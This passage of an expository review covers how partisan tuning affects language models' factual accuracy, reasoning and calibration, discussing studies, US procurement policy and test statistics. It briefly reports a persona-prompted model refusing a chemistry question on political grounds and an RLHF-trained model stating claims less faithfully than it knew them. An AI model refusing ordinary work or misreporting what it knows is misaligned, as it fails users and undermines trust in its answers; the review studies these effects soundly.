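A serious objection to balancing is that if one camp really does circulate more falsehoods, a set with equal numbers from each side will hide that fact. Fulay and colleagues cite political scientists who have found partisan differences in susceptibility to misinformation and in trust in science. Whether to balance depends on the purpose of the test. A balanced set shows whether tuning a model toward one camp damages its judgement as much as tuning it toward the other. To estimate how many false claims a user will encounter, a researcher should sample questions from real conversations, even if they are lopsided. Test designers could shorten most arguments about bias by stating which of the two they are measuring.

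### Training on facts and getting a political lean

Fulay and colleagues trained models to recognise facts and then measured their political leaning, the reverse of tuning models towards a camp and checking their facts. They used reward models, which are separate models that score a chatbot's answers in older forms of preference training. If a reward model gives higher scores to one camp's statements, a chatbot trained on those scores will probably drift towards that camp.

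To measure the lean, they had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for police reform to address racism and excessive force, and the right-leaning one calls for more support and power for the police. A reward model scores each statement, and it leans left if the left-leaning statements score higher on average.

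They began with three published reward models that other groups had trained on people's preferences between answers. All three leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further left, though the models also differed in their training data. This was not very surprising, since people's preferences might reflect their politics.

The next experiment was meant to remove the politics. Fulay and colleagues took base models from the Pythia family in three sizes (160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) and trained each size on four datasets of true and false answers:

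- TruthfulQA
- FEVER, which has claims about people, places and things drawn from Wikipedia
- SciQ, a set of science questions
- 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini had generated.

They repeated each of the 12 combinations five times with different splits of the data. In 11 of the 12, the resulting model gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements, and this lean usually grew with model size.

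To check whether hidden political content explained the result, Fulay and colleagues searched the datasets for political keywords and read the matches by hand. They found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets. SciQ had 35 examples on climate change, and FEVER had 10 on politicians. A second search with GPT-3.5, on 1,000 examples from each dataset, also found very little. Before training, they removed the political examples they had found, so the 11 out of 12 result comes from models whose training on these datasets included almost no explicit political content.

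The lean varied a good deal by topic. Fulay and colleagues fitted a regression that gives a general coefficient for right-leaning statements and an adjustment for each topic. Adding the two gives the estimated gap between right and left:

| Topic | Models trained on facts | Published reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
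| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Gun control | −0.05 | −0.72 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

Negative numbers mean the left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so only the order within each column is informative. The gap is largest on climate change in the published models and on labour unions in the models trained on facts. In the models trained on facts, the right-leaning statements scored higher on the death penalty.

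### Four explanations for the lean

The training sets may favour one side in ways that a search for political words would miss. For example, a dataset might correct many myths about vaccines and few about nuclear power, without any reference to a party. Researchers could check this by training new reward models on facts balanced as described above. If the lean disappears, the selection of facts caused it.

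Style is another possible explanation. Fulay and colleagues tested it by training a simple model that only counts words and phrases of up to three words. On the AI-generated facts, this model showed a political lean like that of the reward models, so style may well explain the lean there. On the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relationship to the reward models' lean, and the researchers concluded that style doesn't explain most of the effect.

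Later evidence makes that conclusion look less secure. Word counts are a poor measure of how long an answer is or whether it opens with "No", which are two of the clues that *Judging by the Cover* found in TruthfulQA. It also found clear surface clues in FEVER. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA was then tested on 131 questions whose false answers had the typical style of true ones. It got 26.7% right, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned a good deal about style and apparently little about truth. Training on the cleaned questions raised this to 45.0%. These tests did not involve politics, but Fulay et al. trained their reward models on two of the same datasets. They estimate that all their training took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, so it would take little computing time to repeat their experiment with the cleaned questions and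 with political statements matched for length, hedging and negation.

The models might also have learned in pretraining to associate careful, factual prose with left-leaning politics. If people who write that way on the internet lean left more often than average, training a model to prefer such prose could also move it left. This would explain why larger models lean further left, since they learn more of the associations in their training text.

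The last possibility is that some left-leaning positions fit the evidence better, and a model that learns to recognise truth comes to favour them. Climate change is the strongest case for this, yet the models trained on facts showed only a modest gap there. The gap was more than three times as large on labour unions, where most of the disagreement is about values. Whether unions are good doesn't follow from facts about chemistry and geography, so it's hard to see how evidence alone could produce that pattern.

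An experiment could distinguish the last two explanations if researchers first sorted the political statements into those that contain a checkable claim and those that express only a value. If the models respond to evidence, training on facts should raise the scores of well-supported claims from both camps, including right-leaning ones such as the safety record of nuclear power, and leave the scores of value statements unchanged. If the models have learned an association, scores should also rise for left-leaning value statements, and should rise less for well-supported right-leaning claims than for equally well-supported left-leaning ones.

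Until someone does this, the finding is more a warning about truthfulness datasets than a discovery about politics. GPT-3.5 also wrote both sides of every political pair, and its right-leaning statements were not always convincing. When Fulay and colleagues asked a small Gemma model to label the statements, it gave the left-leaning ones an average 81% probability of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative.

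### Could tuning to the right correct errors?

Tuning a left-leaning model to the right could plausibly correct factual errors. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google had wanted diverse pictures, but these were historically false. A language model's text could have similar errors, for example if its developer had trained it to avoid true statements that embarrass the left.

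The results of Fulay and colleagues count against the simplest version of this argument. If a left lean consisted largely of factual errors, training on facts should push models to the right, but in their experiment it mostly pushed them left. However, they trained small base models rather than finished chatbots, and style may explain part of the shift. Given the death penalty result, a correction might still work on some topics.

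A balanced test can distinguish a real correction from a change of bias. Imagine 100 claims of each type, with these numbers of correct verdicts:

| Model | True, suits left | False, suits left | True, suits right | False, suits right | Total out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90 | 78 | 78 | 90 | 336 |
| Right-tuned model, errors corrected | 90 | 88 | 88 | 90 | 356 |
| Right-tuned model, bias reversed | 78 | 90 | 90 | 78 | 336 |

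The starting model accepts too many of the left's false claims and rejects too many of the right's true ones. In the second row, tuning has fixed many of those mistakes and created no new ones, so accuracy rises from 84% to 89%. In the third, tuning has only reversed the bias. But if the test had contained 150 claims in each of the two middle columns and 50 in each of the outer ones, the model with the reversed bias would have scored 87% and the starting model 81%, so the reversal would have looked like a six-point gain in truthfulness.

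The results support the correction argument only if a right-tuned model gets better at rejecting false left-wing claims and accepting true right-wing ones without getting worse on the other two types of claim. It must also improve more than the neutral control, since any tuning that makes a model answer more directly could raise its score. A left-tuned model from the same pair shouldn't improve in the same way. The claims must also be absent from the tuning data, or the test would only show that the model can memorise answers.

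Even if a model passed, that would not prove that right-wing tuning is the best remedy. Training on the same corrected facts without any political slant might work as well, and the neutral control is the natural way to test this.

### The US government's definition of truth-seeking

The premise of the correction argument is now official policy in the United States. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). It claims that ideological biases built into AI models can distort the quality and accuracy of their output, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the worst of these biases. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), describes biased outputs that come "at the cost of accuracy".

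The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer truthfully when users want factual information or analysis. It must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers.

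The neutrality principle has an exception for judgements that the user asks for or can readily see. A developer could perhaps argue that an openly labelled partisan model qualifies. The truth-seeking principle has no such exception, so the order sensibly treats slant and accuracy separately. But the order doesn't specify any questions, sources or pass mark.

In December 2025 the budget office's director, Vought (2025), told agencies to put both principles into new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Under his memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, sellers must supply a usage policy, a summary of how the model works and how it scored on standard tests, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, and for accuracy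 or honesty scores on both ambiguous and straightforward questions. The rules exempt national security systems, and the memo will expire in December 2027 unless the director extends it.

Agencies have implemented this differently. A contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) keeps both principles and sets separate tests for them, with benchmarks for accuracy and pairs of opposed prompts for bias. If the government asks, contractors who adapt someone else's model must disclose any fine-tuning and how they expect it to change the model's behaviour. The department can withhold payment if a contractor breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem.

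By contrast, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, made its June 2026 draft stricter on this point than its March draft, as Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* explains. The final clause, dated 28 September 2026 and effective 19 October, dropped most of these requirements. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that it replaces the two principles with a single duty for contractors to make reasonable efforts to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds that the ban on embedding partisan judgements was removed. The government may still test models for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content".

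The executive order remains in force, so agencies still have to buy models that follow its principles. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could label content they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with the supplier. The accuracy requirement has a similar weakness because, without a public set of questions, whoever chooses the questions for a contract largely decides which models count as truth-seeking.

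### Bias tests from OpenAI and Anthropic

The bias tests that Vought suggests use pairs of prompts on political topics, and developers have published tests of slant that fit this description at least loosely. OpenAI's test, from October 2025, has about 500 questions, some neutral and some politically loaded. Another model grades the answers for five faults, including presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Anthropic's test, from November 2025, uses pairs of requests from opposite political sides and measures whether the model helps both equally well, whether it acknowledges opposing views, and how often it refuses.

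A model could pass either test while getting its facts wrong. Asked to argue for and against a higher minimum wage, it might invent a study for each side, and the two answers would look even-handed if they were equally well written. An accurate model can also do badly, because a truthful model should treat some opposing requests differently, such as one user's request for an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism and another's for an essay arguing that they don't.

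For a deliberately partisan model, a poor score on these tests mostly shows that the tuning worked. The answers are still useful, because someone could extract the factual claims from both sides of each pair, check them against sources that both camps accept, and count the false claims on each side.

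## Measuring factual accuracy and reasoning after tuning

Given matched models and a fair set of questions, a researcher can measure the effects of tuning by comparing each model's scores on the same questions before and after. Korver and colleagues did this in an April 2026 audit of models made with the PoliTune method, whose inventors had measured only political stance. The audit is the most direct published evidence on whether partisan tuning makes models less accurate or less capable. Korver and colleagues conclude that it weakens reasoning and makes models get more facts wrong. They tested only four tuned models on a few hundred questions, so it is hard to tell which of the losses are real and what could have caused them.

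### What the audit covered

Korver and colleagues took their criteria from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a speaker argues legitimately only if the argument is true, sincere and in keeping with social norms. They measured truth by accuracy on factual questions, social norms by equal treatment of liberals and conservatives, and sincerity by how far a model had taken on its assigned ideology. The sincerity measure is odd, since we would call a person who adopted views on instruction insincere. They added persuasiveness as a fourth measure.

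The study used PoliTune's data and DPO to tune Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, once to the left and once to the right. It also tested seven models (the same two plus Qwen 2.5, Phi-4, Gemma 3, Grok 2 and GPT-4.1) with a role prompt, "You will act as a politically right-wing person" or its left-wing equivalent. Only four of the resulting 18 partisan versions had changed weights, and all four came from small models, so the finding that larger partisan models were more truthful is about role prompts rather than tuning.

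To test reasoning, they used two of the 57 subjects in MMLU, formal logic and logical fallacies. In formal logic, a model mostly has to translate sentences into symbols or judge whether an argument is valid. In logical fallacies, it mostly has to recognise or name a bad argument, which partly depends on vocabulary. To test factual accuracy, they used 90 TruthfulQA questions that they considered politically sensitive, from categories such as stereotypes, conspiracies and religion, and another 169 that they counted as political knowledge, from categories such as law and economics.

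### The logic scores

Korver and colleagues report these percentages of correct answers on the two logic subjects:

| Model | Tuned left | Starting model | Tuned right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51.21 | 61.10 | 60.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.01 | 50.62 | 26.59 |

The reported trade-off between political alignment and reasoning is inconsistent across models. Llama lost 9.9 points on reasoning when tuned to the left and 0.17 points, or about half a question, when tuned to the right. Mistral lost 5.6 points when tuned to the left and 24.0 when tuned to the right. The right-tuned models lost more on average, 12.1 points compared with 7.8 for the left-tuned models, but almost all of that loss came from the right-tuned Mistral, which looks broken.

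The right-tuned Llama and Mistral learned from the same dataset, but only Mistral got worse at logic, so right-wing opinions alone don't explain the decline. Left-wing opinions also had uneven effects, and seem to have harmed Llama more than Mistral. These differences depended on the combination of model and data, or on chance.

### Separating a loss from luck

The role of luck depends on the number of questions. If two models answer *n* questions each and get shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ right, the standard error of the difference is

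$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Korver and colleagues don't give the number of questions, *n*. The MMLU test set has 126 questions on formal logic and 163 on logical fallacies, so the natural guess is 289. This doesn't fit perfectly, because 26.59% of 289 is 76.8, which isn't a whole number of questions. They may have averaged the scores for the two subjects instead of pooling the questions, which would leave the standard error almost the same.

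| Tuned model | Change in points | Standard error | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, left | −9.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Llama, right | −0.2 | 4.1 | below 0.1 |
| Mistral, left | −5.6 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Mistral, right | −24.0 | 3.9 | 6.1 |

The last loss is far too large to be due to chance. The left-tuned Mistral's loss could easily be due to chance, since a difference at least that large would turn up about one time in six even if tuning had no effect. The left-tuned Llama's loss falls in between. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in sixty, but there were four chances to find one. A strict correction for four comparisons lowers the threshold to one in eighty, which the Llama's loss does not meet.

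The right-tuned Llama's result also doesn't prove that partisan tuning can be done without lowering a model's score. Its standard error is 4.1 points, so the data fit anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 8.

These calculations treat the models as if they had answered different questions, but they answered the same ones. If Korver and colleagues compared the answers question by question, they could get much more out of the same test. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong tell us nothing about the difference, so only the others count. If the starting model alone is right on *b* questions and the tuned model alone on *c*, the standard error becomes

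$$SE_{paired} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

Suppose the left-tuned Llama got 44 questions wrong that the starting model got right, and 15 right that the starting model got wrong. The net loss is 29 questions, or 10 points, almost exactly what Korver and colleagues found. Pairing the answers by question gives a standard error of 2.6 points, so the loss is nearly 4 standard errors and hard to dismiss as chance. If the tuned model had instead lost 86 questions and gained 57, the net loss would be the same, but pairing would hardly reduce the standard error. The published percentages are consistent with both cases, so anyone who runs such a test should publish the individual answers.

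### How many questions a test needs

A researcher can turn the calculation around and ask how many questions a test needs. By the usual convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real loss at the 5% significance level. Without pairing, this requires

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a loss of 2 points, from 61% to 59%, takes 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.0004, or about 9,400 questions per model. The table gives the figures for other losses from 61%. The paired column assumes that exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of the questions.

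| Loss to detect | Questions without pairing | Questions with pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 380 | 110 |
| 5 points | 1,500 | 460 |
| 2 points | 9,400 | 2,900 |
| 1 point | 37,500 | 11,800 |

An unpaired test with 289 questions can reliably detect only losses of at least 11 or 12 points, so it could well miss a model's loss of a tenth of its reasoning ability.

The obvious fix is to run more of MMLU, which has about 14,000 test questions, enough to detect a 2-point loss even without pairing. But an average over 57 subjects can hide a loss confined to a few of them. A 10-point drop in two subjects of average size would lower the overall score by less than half a point. It makes sense to report the overall score as the main result and the subject scores as a guide to what to test next.

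Adding more test questions doesn't reduce the chance variation that comes from training itself. Korver and colleagues report one score for each tuned model, and a second copy tuned on the same data might score differently. Scores of 27%, 44% and 46% from three right-tuned copies of Mistral would suggest that one training run had failed, while three scores near 27% would point to the data or the training settings. Three short runs with a small adapter take little compute, so this is probably the most useful check still to be added to the audit.

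### A score close to guessing

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses at random gets about 25% right. The right-tuned Mistral got 26.59%, which is well within one standard error of guessing. A score this low could mean that the model can no longer reason, or only that it no longer answers multiple-choice questions in the expected way.

The tuned model might choose the same letter every time, which would give it about a quarter of the marks. Or it might respond to a question about syllogisms with a paragraph of opinion, from which the scoring program can't extract a letter. Suppose unusable answers count as wrong and the model reasons as well as before, getting 50.6% of its usable answers right. If about 47% of its answers were unusable, it would score 26.6%. The published score is therefore consistent with either a model that has lost the ability to reason or one that reasons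 as well as before but ignores the format about half the time.

A few simple checks would distinguish these cases:

- Count the answers that contain no valid letter.
- Count how often the model chooses each letter, then shuffle the options and see whether its choices follow the content or the position.
- Skip the written answer and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the four options.

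If the last method brings the score back to about 50%, the model still has the knowledge, and the tuning has damaged only its ability to express it. The damage may be a minor problem for a campaign that wants to use the model to write leaflets, but the result would refute a claim that ideology harms reasoning.

The right-tuned Mistral also had the largest drop on the TruthfulQA questions, where it had to write an answer in its own words, so a failure to give letters can't explain that drop. Together, the two results suggest more general damage to the model, but badly chosen training settings also produce such damage. Agiza and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.0003 for their models, which is on the high side for DPO, and a rate that suits Llama may be too high for Mistral.

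### The political questions

Korver and colleagues show the TruthfulQA results as bar charts and describe the main differences in words. Accuracy generally fell more in the tuned models than in the role-prompted ones, particularly on the right. But they also write that the left-tuned models did better on the politically sensitive questions, and they credit the left-leaning data with teaching the models to recognise sensitive contexts. (Their wording leaves it unclear whether "better" means better than the starting models or better than the left-prompted ones.)

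These tests are even shorter than the logic test. For scores near 60%, the standard error of an unpaired difference is about 7 points on the 90 sensitive questions and 5 points on the 169 knowledge questions. The tests could therefore reliably detect only losses of about 20 and 15 points, respectively. Small differences between the bars, including the small improvement on the left, mean very little.

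The scoring method adds more uncertainty. Korver and colleagues used BLEURT, a small language model trained to judge how similar two sentences are, to match each response to the closest of TruthfulQA's listed answers. The response counted as correct if that answer was a true one. When the question is where Barack Obama was born, the listed answers include "Barack Obama was born in the U.S." and "Barack Obama was born in Kenya".

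Similarity scoring works well for short, direct answers. But a partisan model might write that Obama was born in Hawaii, although millions of people still believe he was born in Kenya. This answer is accurate, but because it mentions both places, it could be scored as closer to a reference answer naming either one. Incoherent answers are also matched to the closest reference answer, so some of a broken model's answers will be marked correct.

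Marking 200 answers by hand, without knowing which model wrote each one, would show how serious this is. For another part of the audit, Korver and colleagues had 50 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, rate 100 responses about politicians for toxicity. The ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with scores from large language models, but of −0.001 with Detoxify, a widely used classifier based on BERT, an older and smaller type of language model. They report no such check for BLEURT, which is also based on BERT but does a different job and may do it well.

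What a model asserts can also differ from what it knows. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested this in a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers gave the model positive, negative or no information and recorded what it then claimed. The association between the information and the claims, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.575 before the training to 0.269 after it. The model's beliefs, which the researchers estimated with multiple-choice questions, did not deteriorate in the same way, so the model seemed to know the truth as well as before but reported it less reliably.

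That training aimed to satisfy users and had nothing to do with political parties, but partisan tuning could easily have a similar effect. The model might then do as well as before on a multiple-choice test but write essays full of errors. Testing each fact in both formats would help identify the cause. If only the written answers get worse, the tuning has changed what the model tends to say. If both get worse, it has probably damaged the model's knowledge or its ability to use that knowledge.

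### Strength of stance or direction?

Korver and colleagues also claim that stronger alignment goes with lower truthfulness. This would be an important result, because it would mean that each step away from the centre costs some accuracy, whichever the direction. Their appendix gives the correlations behind the claim:

| Political measure | Sensitive questions | Knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
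| Language models' left–right score | −0.55 | −0.03 |
| Political Compass, economic | −0.51 | 0.03 |
| Political Compass, social | −0.60 | −0.15 |
| Sentiment towards liberals and conservatives | −0.50 | 0.01 |

These measures run from left to right, so a strongly left-wing model gets a very low score and a centrist model gets a score in the middle. A negative correlation with accuracy therefore means that models further to the right did worse, but it does not show whether models further from the centre did worse.

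The paper describes the language models' score in two opposite ways. The main text gives −10 as the most right-leaning score, but the prompt in the appendix defines −10 as very left-leaning. The appendix must be correct, because the score has a correlation of 0.96 with the economic axis of the Political Compass, which increases towards the right. For anger and toxicity, Korver and colleagues took absolute values, which measure strength regardless of direction. They don't mention doing so for the political scores, which could hardly correlate so closely with each other if they had.

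An invented example shows how much this matters. Four models have political scores of −8, −4, 4 and 8:

| Pattern | −8 | −4 | 4 | 8 | Correlation with direction | Correlation with strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong stances cost accuracy | 60% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 0 | −1 |
| Right-wing stances cost accuracy | 80% | 75% | 65% | 60% | about −1 | 0 |

A correlation with the left–right score does not detect the effect of stronger alignment at all in the first pattern, where the claim about it is perfectly true, and appears to support that claim in the second, where it is false. Korver and colleagues later acknowledge the directional reading, writing that alignment with the right may reduce adherence to the norms built into truthfulness tests, but they omit this qualification from their summary of the findings.

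The correlations of roughly −0.5 to −0.6 between a model's political position and its accuracy are weak evidence about tuning, because they come from at most 25 versions of seven models, most of them role-prompted. They also appear only for the sensitive questions, which include religion and conspiracy theories and weren't balanced between the camps. On law and economics, position had almost no linear relationship with accuracy. This could mean that politics doesn't affect accuracy on such questions, or that both sides lose about equally and the losses cancel out.

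A proper test of the claim would compare how far each tuned model has moved politically from its starting model with how much its accuracy has changed, separately for each direction. Copies saved at intervals during training would supply many more data points. If accuracy falls steadily as the left model moves left and as the right model moves right, while the neutral control's accuracy stays the same, then stronger partisanship reduces accuracy.

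### Role prompts and tuned models

Korver and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning produces more effective and fairer partisan models than role prompting does, but that the tuned models reason less well and produce more falsehoods. The evidence that they are fairer is fairly clear. The researchers had the models complete sentences about 40 invented Americans, each described once as liberal and once as conservative, and compared how positive the descriptions were. On a scale where 0 means equal treatment and ±10 is the maximum bias, the role-prompted versions of Mistral scored −3.25 for the left-wing model and +2.50 for the right-wing one. The tuned versions scored −1.25 and +0.50.

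The accuracy comparison is weaker because the two methods did not move the models equally far. The role-prompted models tended to be further left than the tuned ones, whichever side they were assigned. So a right-tuned model usually had a stronger right-wing stance than its role-prompted counterpart, and a left-tuned model had a weaker left-wing one. If strong stances reduce accuracy, that alone could make tuning look worse than prompting on the right and better on the left. This is roughly the pattern Korver and colleagues describe.

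The published logic scores cover only the tuned models and their starting models, so tuning and role prompts cannot be compared on reasoning. Older evidence suggests that a role prompt can affect a model's logic. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) describes models that answered academic questions in assigned personas. As a Trump supporter, one model declined a chemistry question, saying that it believed in supporting the President's policies and not in focusing on scientific knowledge. Even on a shared set of questions chosen to reduce the influence of refusals, there was a 39% relative drop in accuracy on college mathematics between an Obama-supporter and a Trump-supporter persona.

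The integral of a function doesn't depend on political affiliation, so the drop in performance must come from the model imitating a stereotype. Newer models may do this less. But a researcher who uses a role-prompted model as the baseline for a tuned one could be comparing two impaired models.

*When Roles Fail* (2026) reports that models told to act as advocates abandoned the role when checking facts, wherever the instruction appeared and however it was worded. Such a model scores well on accuracy because it has stopped being partisan. Tuning may prevent this, which would make a tuned model a more reliable advocate but a less reliable source. To tell whether a role-prompted model is more accurate than a tuned one, a tester needs to record whether it stayed in its role for each answer and compare accuracy only on the answers where it did.

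In the persuasion part of the audit, 192 American participants rated their agreement with three policy statements before and after reading a model's argument. Models that showed more anger and toxicity in a separate set of responses about politicians tended to produce a larger average change in opinion (a correlation of 0.64). But participants tended to rate arguments as more persuasive when they came from models that did well on the sensitive TruthfulQA questions (a correlation of 0.51). Both results are only suggestive because there were so few models.

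### Did unchecked social media data cause the losses?

Korver and colleagues blame unchecked social media data for the right-tuned Mistral's results. Their guess is reasonable, and other experiments offer some support. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned on two datasets with no partisan purpose: posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and the same amount of text from Reddit. The models became less truthful on TruthfulQA as the tuning got stronger, to a similar extent with both datasets.

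In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) separated the effect of social media's incentives from the effect of its text. They trained a model to predict which Reddit comments would get many votes, then used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning for six other models. They trained one version of each model on Reddit conversations and another on ordinary chatbot conversations, without any Reddit posts. The second version's TruthfulQA score still fell for all six models. Llama-8B's went from −23.0 to −36.2, on an unusual scale where higher is better. Its MMLU score fell only from 54.1% to 53.7%, so it seems to have kept its general knowledge.

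If this result holds up, fact-checking the training posts would not have been enough, because the preference for popular answers is itself a problem. But although Scott and Roberts write that factuality declined in all conditions, the three Pythia models trained on Reddit conversations scored higher than before, one of them rising from −23.2 to −5.4. It's also hard to say what a 13-point difference means on a scale of negative numbers.

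The explanation fits PoliTune less well than it first appears, because Llama-3-70B wrote the answers in its preference data, using the posts only as a starting point. Llama-3-70B may have repeated false claims from the posts or added its own, and nobody seems to have checked. But the style and arguments came from another language model, so experiments with raw Reddit text are only a loose comparison.

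The data can't fully explain the lower logic scores, since the right-tuned Llama learned from the same examples and kept its score. It also isn't obvious why false claims about Joe Biden would make a model worse at formal logic. A training run that went wrong seems at least as likely a cause as false claims in the data.

DPO may itself reduce accuracy, since the preferred answer in an unchecked pair may be the less accurate one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that accounts for factual correctness. After the same supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, a Qwen2.5-14B model scored 45.2% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA with ordinary DPO and 56.1% with the factual version. The multiple-choice format has its own weaknesses, but an 11-point gap between two models that differ only in their preference training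 is hard to attribute to politics. Someone who wants a partisan model that stays accurate could apply the same idea by requiring each preferred answer to be correct as well as consistent with the camp's views.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports a similar result. Tuning GPT-4.1 on economics answers that were factually defensible but slanted to either side left its accuracy on GSM8K within a percentage point of the starting model's. Tuning it on 100 false answers about food safety lowered its accuracy by 16.2 points. The false answers did far more harm to the model's arithmetic than the slanted ones, but the datasets differed in more than factual accuracy, since one was academic prose about economics and the other was pseudoscience. The result also doesn't show how tuning affects accuracy about politics, because GSM8K contains no political facts.

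### False claims in longer arguments

Short questions are easy to mark, but people mostly use partisan models to produce arguments. Two large persuasion experiments checked the claims in such arguments. Both mainly tested models that were following instructions, so they show how role prompts affect accuracy in free writing.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for political candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Most of the claims were accurate, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. But in all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-wing ones. Korver and colleagues found a difference in the same direction on sensitive questions, but this one comes from ordinary campaign arguments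 rather than a list of myths and religious beliefs. It doesn't show that tuning a model to the right would have the same effect, because the models may have been trained on text in which right-wing campaign arguments contained more errors.

The other experiment shows how a larger sample can make estimates more precise. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covers conversations between 76,977 people and 19 language models on 707 political issues. Language models and professional fact-checkers assessed 466,769 claims. If a researcher divided that many claims equally between two camps, and about 80% were accurate, the standard error of the difference would be roughly 0.1 points, compared with 4 points for the logic test. The real uncertainty would be larger, because claims from one conversation concern the same issue and often repeat the same mistake. Researchers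 can allow for this by treating the conversation, or even the issue, as the unit of analysis.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the most persuasive models in this experiment gave both the most information and the most misinformation. David Rand, who worked on both experiments, explains in the article that a model that must keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones.

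The same method would work for a mirror pair. Both tuned models, the starting model and the neutral control would write arguments on the same issues, and checkers would assess every factual claim without knowing which model wrote it. They should count errors per answer as well as per claim, because tuning can change how many claims a model makes. For example, the starting model might make 4 checkable claims in a typical answer and a tuned model 10, with 10% of each model's claims false. The two would be equally accurate per claim, but the tuned model's answers would contain two and a half times as many false claims.

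## Measuring calibration and one-sided error

Tuning can reverse a model's bias without changing its overall accuracy, because new errors that favour one camp can replace old errors that favoured the other. The new errors can include rejecting true claims as well as accepting false ones.

In people, rejecting true claims may be a larger problem than believing false ones. Participants in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) gave news that suited their politics an average accuracy rating of 4.27, and news that didn't 3.00. The gap was wider for real news (5.32 against 3.93) than for fake news.

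### Discernment and response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates two things that an accuracy score mixes together. Let *H* be the share of true claims that a model accepts and *F* the share of false claims that it accepts. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. *d′* measures discernment, or how well the model tells true claims from false ones, and is 0 for a model that guesses. The criterion *c* measures response bias, and is negative if the model tends to accept claims and positive if it tends to reject them.

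To find partisan damage, a researcher calculates *c* and *d′* separately for the claims that suit each camp. If *c* is lower for claims that suit the right than for those that suit the left, the model accepts the right's claims more readily. If *d′* falls, the model has become worse at telling true from false. It could even fall below zero, meaning the model accepts false claims more often than true ones. A change in *c* alone can't cause this, because it raises or lowers the acceptance of true and false claims together.

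The formula for *d′* assumes that a model's evidence varies as much for true claims as for false ones. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested a similar assumption on versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using the probability each model gave to its own answers to trivia questions. The evidence for correct answers varied more than the evidence for wrong ones in all 42 conditions. At a standard setting, the spread for wrong answers was an estimated 0.63 times the spread for correct ones in the chat version of Llama, and 0.57 times in Mistral.

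If political claims behave the same way, a change of bias can look like a change of discernment. Suppose the ratio is 0.6, and a model accepts 85% of true congenial claims and 30% of false ones, but 72% of true uncongenial claims and 10% of false ones. Its *d′* is 1.56 for the congenial claims and 1.86 for the uncongenial ones, although its underlying discernment is the same for both. Asking the model for graded confidence instead of a yes or no gives several pairs of *H* and *F*, enough to estimate the ratio and correct for it.

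### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. A researcher sorts *n* answers into *M* bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right:

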